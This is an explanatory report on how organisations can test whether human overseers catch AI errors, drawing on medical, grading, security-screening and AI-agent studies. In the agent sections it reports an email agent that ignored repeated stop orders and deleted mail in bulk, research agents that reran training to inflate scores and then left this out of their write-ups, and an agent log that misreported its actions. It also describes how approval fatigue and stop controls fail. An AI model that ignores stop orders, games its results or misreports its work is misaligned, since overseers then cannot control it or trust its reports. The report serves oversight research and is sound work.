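If the AI's answer sways people, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, people also missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested human oversight of an AI system that got steadily worse in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI. Participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next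 ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they answered, while the other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, participants' accuracy there is also their catch rate. It was 65% for those who saw the advice first and 52% for those who decided first. With only two possible answers, people guessing at random would have caught 50%.

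Nothing in the trial suggests that deciding first helped, though it may not have made things worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it.

The participants who decided first could still classify heart sounds. Their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so many must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

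The EduPanel experts also decided first, but they seldom changed their scores, possibly because their instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong. The instructions in the heart-sound trial instead emphasized how accurate the AI was. Neither study varied its instructions, so this explanation is only a guess, but the hospital could easily test it.

The heart-sound trial is useful as a validation test because, unlike most others, it examines what happens when a good system starts to fail. But the failure was extreme. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, so nobody can tell how much each fault affected the results. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other work to do.

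The trial doesn't report false alarms separately, but their range can be worked out from the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time. Participants rejected about 21% of the AI's right answers if they caught all of its wrong ones, and about 10% if they caught none. False alarms at either rate would take up a lot of time on a ward.

If the hospital's doctors had to decide before seeing the AI's draft, they would normally have to write the summary themselves, which defeats the purpose of the AI system. It would be more practical for the doctor to enter only the most dangerous items, the doses of high-risk drugs, from the chart before seeing the draft. Software would then compare the doctor's doses with the draft's. If they differed, the hospital could send the summary to a second person instead of letting the doctor switch to the AI's figure.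 That would preserve the independent judgment that many of the heart-sound participants gave up. No study here has tried this arrangement, so the hospital would have to test it.

### Redesigns that helped

Showing people evidence seems to work better than showing them the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task unaided. These findings support the side-by-side view that the hospital's analysts proposed, which makes checking quick without offering a verdict.

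Another approach is to show people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two studies, people who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but they had no overall advantage in either study. A hospital has to take any loss of accuracy on correct outputs seriously, because it has 49 safe drafts for each dangerous one. If the arguments made doctors reject one more safe draft in every 100, there would be 490 extra false alarms a year.

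*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its experiments compared debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries with a setup in which a single expert argued for one answer. People corrected their judgments through debate, and those with lower confidence benefited more. AI models acting as judges in place of people did not improve in the same way. Testing a new review process on simulated overseers might save money, but in this case it would have missed the benefit to people.

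Simple warnings can help too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a series of experiments in which a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI system's bias. It found no evidence that the warning worked better for one type of AI error than another. However, the participants were not medical experts and the medical task was simulated, so they may not have cared, as doctors would, whether the AI raised a false alarm or missed a disease. Warnings also have limits. The EduPanel experts knew the AI could be wrong and still let more than half of the planted errors pass.

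People in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects after seeing their first-round results, so feedback may help more than a warning. The hospital could run practice sessions with planted errors, show doctors what they missed, and test them some weeks later with new drafts.

An intervention can also raise the catch rate simply by making people distrust everything, so a hospital that measures only catches might adopt one that doesn't improve people's judgment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an exercise meant to show people a model's weaknesses. The exercise lowered their overall reliance on the model but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

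### Why the results differ

The five main studies differ in almost everything that could affect a catch rate:

| Study | Who checked | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What counted as a catch | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil | Emergency clinicians | Not reported | Correcting or removing the error | 82% of unsupported additions, 27% of wrong abbreviations | Not reported |
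| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 of the 106 scores analysed | Rating agreement with the AI at 1 or 2 out of 5 | 44% | 10% |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | All | None: measured the distance from the fair grade | Not reported | Not measurable |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | Online participants, in groups of three | 35% | Being right where the model alone was wrong | 37% without help, 21% with it | 24% without help, 16% with it |
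| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and medical students | 10%, rising to 100% | Choosing the other of two answers | 58% in the last block | 10–21% in the first block |

The mix of errors alone can greatly change a catch rate. Suppose the clinicians in the discharge trial kept catching 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrong abbreviations. If 90% of the system's errors were additions and the rest were wrong abbreviations, they would catch about 76% of all errors. If only 10% were additions, they would catch about 33%. A software update could shift the mix that much even if the clinicians worked the same way as before.

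The catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. An EduPanel expert who felt doubtful and rated their agreement at 3 counts as having missed the error. Counting a 3 as a catch would probably have raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The hospital's definition is stricter because a doctor must correct the draft or stop it from going out.

In the studies that report how common errors were, they were also much more common than on the hospital's wards. People tend to catch a smaller share of rare errors, so the published detection rates may be too high for the hospital. But the hospital's doctors have a drug chart to check against, which the EduPanel experts and the heart-sound participants lacked. The rarity of errors would lower the hospital's detection rate and the chart would raise it, but nobody knows by how much.

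*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) explains some of the disagreement about AI assistance with a simple model. A person and an AI system each have evidence about which of two answers is true. The strength of the evidence is its log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence would be if one answer were true than if the other were. The person chooses according to whether

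w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

is positive or negative, where H stands for the human, A for the AI, and the weights w show how much the person relies on each.

Suppose a doctor checks a ward note and finds evidence that is three times as likely if a dose is right as if it is wrong. An AI assistant reports equally strong evidence. If the assistant used a separate source, such as the pharmacy record, the combined evidence is nine times as likely if the dose is right (3 × 3). If it read the same ward note, its agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at three. A doctor who treats the second case like the first will be too confident. Even a very accurate assistant can be of little use as a second check, because it makes the same mistakes as the doctor for the same reasons.

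People can also rely on AI too little. In the same paper, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found both too much and too little reliance in one fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overrated their own judgment, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. These people would therefore appear to trust the AI too much in a test full of confident AI errors and too little in a test with mostly good advice.

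The effect of AI support also depends on how well the AI performs on each case. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed ten intensive-care cases with different kinds of AI support. AI predictions made their judgments slightly better in some cases and much worse in others. According to the article, the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The average effect in such a study depends on how many misleading cases the researchers include.

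For these reasons, the hospital can't adopt a catch rate from any of these studies, or an average of their rates, but it can use the studies to plan its own test. The low rates are a good reason to run a small formative test first. If doctors caught only 60% of dangerous errors, they would miss about eight in 20 trials, which would show that the process was far from ready for a validation test with a 95% target. The studies can also suggest errors to plant. Clinicians in the discharge trial usually missed wrongly expanded abbreviations, which aren't among the four kinds of error in the hospital's test set. If the hospital's AI system expands abbreviations, its experts should add some dangerous examples of this error to the next set.

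## Testing oversight of AI agents' actions

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. It can delete files or spend money before its overseer has seen anything, whereas a wrong discharge summary does no harm until somebody relies on it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working history and lost her instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had ordered it to stop three times, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The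 AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to terminate the agent there.

Yue noticed the error and knew what she wanted to happen, so a test that scored only detection would have counted this as a catch. With agents, catching an error too late counts as missing it. The error may also develop over dozens of steps that each look harmless, and the overseer may see only a short summary of them.

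### Three ways to oversee an agent

Suppose a mail-order company uses an agent to maintain its customer database. In an eight-hour shift, the agent makes 200 changes, such as merging duplicate accounts and correcting addresses. One change deletes 3,000 valid customer records, because the agent treated every account with no orders in the past two years as closed. The database keeps deleted records for 60 seconds and then erases them permanently.

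The company could have someone approve each change before it runs, watch the changes and interrupt when something goes wrong, or review the finished work at the end of the shift. Each arrangement has its own critical task:

| Arrangement | Critical task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Refuse the deletion | The deletion never runs, in this form or an equivalent one |
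| Watching and interrupting | Stop the agent and undo the deletion | All valid records are back within 60 seconds, and the agent can't delete them again |
| Reviewing finished work | Find the error and have it corrected | The database is correct before anyone relies on it |

The words "or an equivalent one" matter because an agent may try to reach the same goal with a different command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends giving users separate ways to deny a single action and to rule out an entire approach.

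In this example, even a perfect end-of-shift reviewer could only report the loss, because the records disappeared hours earlier. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that oversight should depend on an action's impact. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. The paper also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as moving a file to a recycle bin.

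As with medical devices, the company should make the system's design safer before it tests any overseers. If the database kept deleted records for 30 days, an overseer who noticed the error the next morning could still restore them. The rest of the example assumes that the company can't make this change yet.

### How people oversee agents now

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, occasionally monitored it while it worked, and reviewed the result. They talked most about the final review.

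Few developers monitored agents in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed. Developers tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. When they noticed a problem while an agent was working, their attempts to correct it often failed. One developer said an agent given the right information "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

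In the final review, developers relied on several shortcuts. They treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They skimmed explanations and summaries for signs of trouble. Some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Others were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code in serious projects.

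Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to read. That is plausible, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The interviews took place in summer 2025, and developers who now leave agents running for hours may have more reason to monitor them.

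Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more pessimistic, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now develop and deploy agents weakens oversight. Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and interrupts users with requests for approval until they stop paying attention. Users also get less practice at the underlying work, which makes them less able to judge it.

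They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simplified summaries, which give the next users even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the plan is still running. They say better explanations and logs help but won't solve the problem, because they can't remove the fatigue of a long session. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

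This is a position paper, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The evidence for approval fatigue now includes a large experiment. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes people's skills comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

### Approving each action

Requiring approval lets a person stop each action before it happens, which makes it look like the safest arrangement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests.

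The 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and approving the request did no damage.

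Testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that replaces most requests for approval. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%) and missed 116, of which the testers had refused only six. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point. A company that already uses an automated check should therefore test whether its overseers catch the errors that the check misses.

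The experiment has the main features of a good validation test: a planted error, a fixed definition of a catch and a purpose hidden from the testers. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands, and it published the results to support a change to its own product.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people allowed an AI agent's excessive actions and how often they blocked necessary ones. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the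 excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false stop rate of about 6%.

People may have done better here than in Anthropic's experiment because more than a third of the actions were excessive and the requests described them in plain language. But the results varied widely by action. Of the 34 people, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone might reasonably welcome the call to the airport, so approving it is not clearly a miss. The mail-order company should plant actions that no competent overseer would want, such as deleting valid records.

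Reducing the number of requests did not help in this study. A second group saw ten requests instead of eighteen, because an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and they blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked about 40% of excessive actions overall. Fewer requests might still help over a whole shift, since eighteen are probably too few to tire anyone.

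People who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the mail-order company's overseer could handle 200 approvals in 26 minutes, but nobody can tell in eight seconds whether 3,000 accounts are really closed. If only ten of the 200 changes are deletions, the company could require approval for those alone and allow five minutes for each. That would take 50 minutes, and one request in ten would be harmful instead of one in 200. The company would still have to test whether its overseers used the five minutes to check.

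### Watching and interrupting

Suppose the company instead has an overseer watch the changes on a screen. The harmful deletion might go like this:

| Seconds after the deletion | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 | The screen shows "Removed 3,000 closed accounts" |
| 25 | The overseer notices that the number is unusually high |
| 45 | The overseer has opened a record and found a valid warranty |
| 50 | The overseer presses "Stop" |
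| 55 | The agent stops |
| 60 | The deletion becomes permanent |
| 75 | The overseer finds the "Restore" command, which no longer works |

The overseer recognised the error and pressed "Stop" in time, and the agent obeyed, but the company still lost 3,000 customers' records. "Stop" prevented further changes without undoing the deletion. The overseer would have succeeded only if

display delay + time to notice + time to check + time to restore < 60 seconds.

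In this case the sum is 15 + 10 + 20 + 30 = 75 seconds. Better training might cut a few seconds, but a single button that stopped the agent and undid its last change would have saved the records at second 50 or soon after. A stop button can meet a legal requirement without including the step that prevents the harm.

Experiments on interruption suggest that people become cautious when they watch an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents operating websites that contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. This was partly because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling to the bottom of a page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written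 plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

Since overseers may stop the agent too readily, the company has to count false stops as well as catches.

### Reviewing finished work

Someone who reviews an agent's work after it has finished has more time but usually depends on the agent's own account of what it did. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analysed users' reports of agents' failures, people currently have to rely on that account, which may be inaccurate, or go through the record of the agent's actions themselves.

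Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how misleading such a report can be. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked two AI agents to invent a method for training AI models. Both agents struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better-looking score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Anthropic's Fable 5 described its reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

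Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The main problem, as with a missing allergy, was what they left out, so a reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence might have found little wrong. The researchers had to examine the agents' work itself. Similarly, the mail-order company's reviewer should start from the database's record of changes, compare the number of customers before and after the shift, and only then read the agent's summary.

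A log written by the agent is not independent evidence, even if it is detailed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant order. The participant believed it, but the cart on the website contained only two.

In another of their studies, 12 people judged whether finished runs had produced the right answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants reviewed some runs with the standard display of the agent's steps and screenshots, and others with a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display seems to have prevented two false alarms, and people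 found errors somewhat faster with it. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrong ticks may have made people more confident. In an earlier study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A company that asked its reviewers which display they trusted more might therefore choose the wrong one. *Looks Fine to Me* likewise found that neither activity nor confidence was good evidence of a proper check.

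### A test with scripted runs

If each participant supervised a live agent, some would never meet the harmful deletion and others would meet a different error. The company can avoid this by giving everyone the same recorded or scripted run. To prepare one, it would:

1. copy the database, with invented customers but the usual screens and controls;
2. have the agent work in the copy, and record its actions, messages and delays;
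3. have two experts check the recording and remove any errors they find;
4. insert the harmful deletion and adjust everything that depends on it, such as later customer counts;
5. script what happens if the overseer asks a question, refuses an action, stops the agent or restores a record.

The last step is the hardest because a recording can't respond to everything a person might do. A facilitator can use a prepared list of answers to respond to unexpected questions. If the agent normally finishes its current action before stopping, the script should include that delay.

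Some errors should test the shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. One run could have a sensible plan that the agent doesn't follow, and another could pass every automatic check but change the wrong records. The results would show which shortcuts are safe enough to keep.

The company should also test the stop control with the live agent, because a script can't show whether a stop message sent from a phone will work. These trials need no participants, so the company can run hundreds. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, 300 successful stops would rule out failure rates above about 1%. The trials should cover difficult conditions, including a very long task, since Yue's agent behaved well with a small inbox.

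Before the test, the company has to define a safe state. For the database, this means every valid record is present, no change is half finished and the agent can't resume without permission. Stopping the agent halfway through merging two accounts can leave some orders without a customer, so overseers may need a way to let it finish that one action or to undo it.

Suppose 20 overseers each watch a one-hour run with 25 changes, one of which is the harmful deletion. The company gets these results:

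| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Noticed the error within 60 seconds | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Pressed "Stop" within 60 seconds | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Reached a safe state within 60 seconds | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Stopped a valid change | 24 of 480 (5%) |

Only five of the 20 people prevented the harm, so the catch rate is 25%. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 47%, but even the top of that range is too low for the company to rely on its overseers. Nine people noticed the error but still lost the records, so the company should work on the controls first. Fixing only the controls could raise the catch rate to 70% at most, because the other six people noticed nothing in time.

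The company should measure speed by the share of all participants who reached a safe state within 60 seconds. The average time of the five who succeeded leaves out the 15 who failed, so an average of, say, 48 seconds might make the window seem long enough even though most participants failed. If the company also records how long the other 15 would have needed, it can estimate how many more would succeed with a five-minute window.

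A false stop rate of 5% means about ten false stops in a shift with 199 valid changes. If each holds up the agent for ten minutes, the company loses about 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The company may accept this delay for deletions but not for corrected addresses.

As in the hospital's test, errors are more common here than in real work (one change in 25 instead of one in 200). The company could also have a few overseers watch a full shift to see whether they do much worse.

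### Where the medical method fits agents

Medical device usability methods work well for testing approvals and stop controls. The mail-order company can watch an overseer approve the wrong deletion, just as an infusion pump's maker can watch a nurse press the wrong button. In both cases the critical task is clear, experts can agree on the right answer in advance, and an observer can find out which part of the interface caused the error. A device test should uncover failures like those of the nine people who noticed the deletion but failed to reverse it.

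Testing overseers with planted errors works much less well for open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both results. The agents' weaknesses included poor judgment about what was worth publishing and failure to back out of dead ends. It would be hard to plant such an error of judgment and score overseers on catching it, because experts may disagree about when a line of research has become a dead end. An organisation can still plant clear-cut errors, such as leaving repeated runs out of a report, but a good catch rate for those would be little evidence that overseers can recognise weak research.

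Large teams of agents can also make more changes than one person can read, let alone approve. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when needed. If each of four agents made 200 changes in an eight-hour shift, one person would face a change every 36 seconds. With 50 agents, it would be one every three seconds. Failures can also arise between agents, for example when one doesn't pass on information that another needs, so there may be no single wrong action to plant in a test. The company can test how overseers respond to the few cases that automatic checks refer to them, but it has to test separately whether those checks refer the right cases.

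The method also cannot test how well overseers catch very rare failures. If an agent deletes valid records once in 1,000 shifts, an overseer who works 220 shifts a year will see this about once every four and a half years. A simulation can show whether people know how to restore the records, but no affordable test can reproduce years of watching an agent that makes no serious mistakes. Testers also cannot plant a failure that nobody has imagined. The company should limit what the agent can delete when the harm would be rare and irreversible, whatever its overseers score in the test.

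## Retesting after changes and checking overseers at work

Suppose the hospital corrects the flaws it found and runs a new validation test, which both its doctors and its nurses pass. The result applies to one version of the AI system, one screen, one workload and one group of people. A year later, the vendor has replaced the model twice, a third of the doctors have moved to other hospitals, and the rest have grown used to the system. The hospital can't assume its overseers would still pass.

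Device makers face a milder form of this problem when they modify a device already on the market. The FDA wants them to analyse the risks of everything the change affects, directly or indirectly. If those risks are serious enough to require a new validation test, makers can limit it to the affected tasks. If they changed the device because of use errors, the FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new versions and asking whether the new one could cause any other difficulty.

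Retesting only the tasks that a change affects works well for an infusion pump, because a new keypad mainly affects the tasks that involve the keypad. But a new AI model can change the errors anywhere in a draft, even when the screen stays the same. For example, a new version might invent fewer drugs but sometimes confuse left and right when it describes an operation. The hospital's earlier test contained no such errors, so it did not measure whether doctors would catch them.

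### Deciding how much to retest

The hospital could put each change through four steps:

1. Ask whether the change could affect the drafts, the evidence that overseers see, the overseers themselves or their working conditions. If not, record the reason and run no test.
2. If the AI system's errors could change, compare drafts from the old and new versions. If no dangerous kind of error is new, clearly more common or harder to spot, no test with overseers is necessary.
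3. If the change affects only some critical tasks or one user group, run a partial retest with those tasks or that group.
4. If the change affects the whole check, or nobody can tell what it affects, run a full retest.

Three changes at the hospital would lead to different decisions:

| Change | What the hospital finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A new letterhead on printed summaries | The drafts and the overseers' screen stay the same | No test |
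| A new version of the AI model | It sometimes confuses left and right, which the old version did not | Partial retest with planted left–right errors |
| Ten doctors on duty each day instead of 12 | Each draft gets 3.3 minutes instead of four | Full retest for doctors, partial retest for nurses |

The nurses need a partial retest because busier doctors may take longer to answer their calls about wrong doses. The FDA tells device makers to look for indirect effects like this.

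Before switching to the new model, the hospital can run both versions on the same patients' records. Software can list the drugs, doses, allergies and other important details that differ between the two drafts, and clinicians can check those against the chart. This is much faster than checking every draft in full. But an error that occurs in one draft in 1,000 would appear 50 times a year, and a comparison of 1,000 patients has only a 63% chance of including it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 patients.

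A partial retest can still be large, because left–right errors also need at least 59 trials without a miss. A hospital can't run one every month, so its contract should require the vendor to announce updates and let the hospital keep the old version until it has checked the new one. The hospital should compare each new version with the one in its last validation test, not just with the previous version, because ten small changes could add up to a large one that nobody tested.

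Staff turnover is gradual, so no single date would trigger a retest. The old result may still apply if the new doctors have similar training and experience, but the hospital has less reason to trust it as more of the people it tested leave. Testing every year, even when nothing obvious has changed, would account for turnover and might also reveal a gradual loss of skill.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

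The evidence for such a loss is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured clinicians' performance without AI after they had used it routinely. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies (camera inspections of the bowel) at four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

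*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to reading this as a loss of skill. The before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not significantly decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI use and 27.2% afterwards. Unaided skill did not change significantly in either the experienced or the inexperienced doctors. However, the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, so a moderate loss remains possible.

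In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) explain why an organisation might let skills decline even if it bears the full cost of errors. When an automated checker works well, human skill adds less, so paying for practice seems less worthwhile. In their simulation, an organisation with a moderately good checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the organisation stops routine practice and detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but 21.5% when it first fails. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they show how a test with the checker switched on could miss a serious weakness.

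The hospital's new side-by-side view is an aid of this kind. After two years with it, doctors might no longer know where to find outstanding test results without it. The hospital should test some doctors with the view switched off. If they do badly, it should retrain them, but it also needs a fallback it can use at once, such as delaying summaries or sending them to a pharmacist, because the view could fail before the retraining is done.

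Some industries require people to keep practising. According to Gan and Gan, licensed US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Those who don't must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Operators also take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the catch rate the organisation needs, not on a number of hours.

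### How airports plant threats in live work

A yearly test doesn't measure how overseers perform in the months between tests. Airports measure their security screeners continuously with threat image projection (TIP), which adds X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives to the scans of real passengers' bags. Airports typically do this for 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the scan again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

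Threat image projection (TIP) records how many planted threats each screener catches. It also makes threats less rare, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. The records can reveal changes in detection within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high.

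Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many each screener had to see before the score was reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences instead of luck. It rises with the number of planted threats according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

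r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of the original test and r_k that of a test k times as long. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. Four times as many would give 4 × 0.7 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 0.9, the level that Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score has consequences for the individual.

They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests, so the scores can help identify weak performers and track changes. However, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items, so an airport can't assume someone who catches 90% of planted threats would catch 90% of real ones.

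One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged about a third unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The effect on miss rates may be small, though. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger estimated that removing threats poorly aligned with the rest of the bag would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

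Familiarity is another possible reason. The average score at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. As scores approached the maximum, they also differentiated less between screeners. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem with errors planted in research papers. The first set was so basic that AI reviewers quickly reached the top of the scale, and making better errors often meant deleting text.

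The measurement can also stop unintentionally. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, some airports switched TIP off for an extended period because the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP data. The report also describes separate covert tests that local staff ran at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests, probably in part because they had recognised the local testers. The hospital should have someone from outside the ward run its tests and confirm each month that planted errors are still appearing.

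### Planting errors in live summaries

Suppose the hospital plants a dangerous error in one draft in 100. That gives 500 planted errors a year, 350 for the doctors and 150 for the nurses. If all the doctors took part and they caught 333 of their 350, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 92% to 97%. But a doctor who checks eight drafts a day on 220 days a year would see only about 18 planted errors a year, and would need more than five years to see 100. The hospital can therefore use the results to judge the doctors as a group but not individually.

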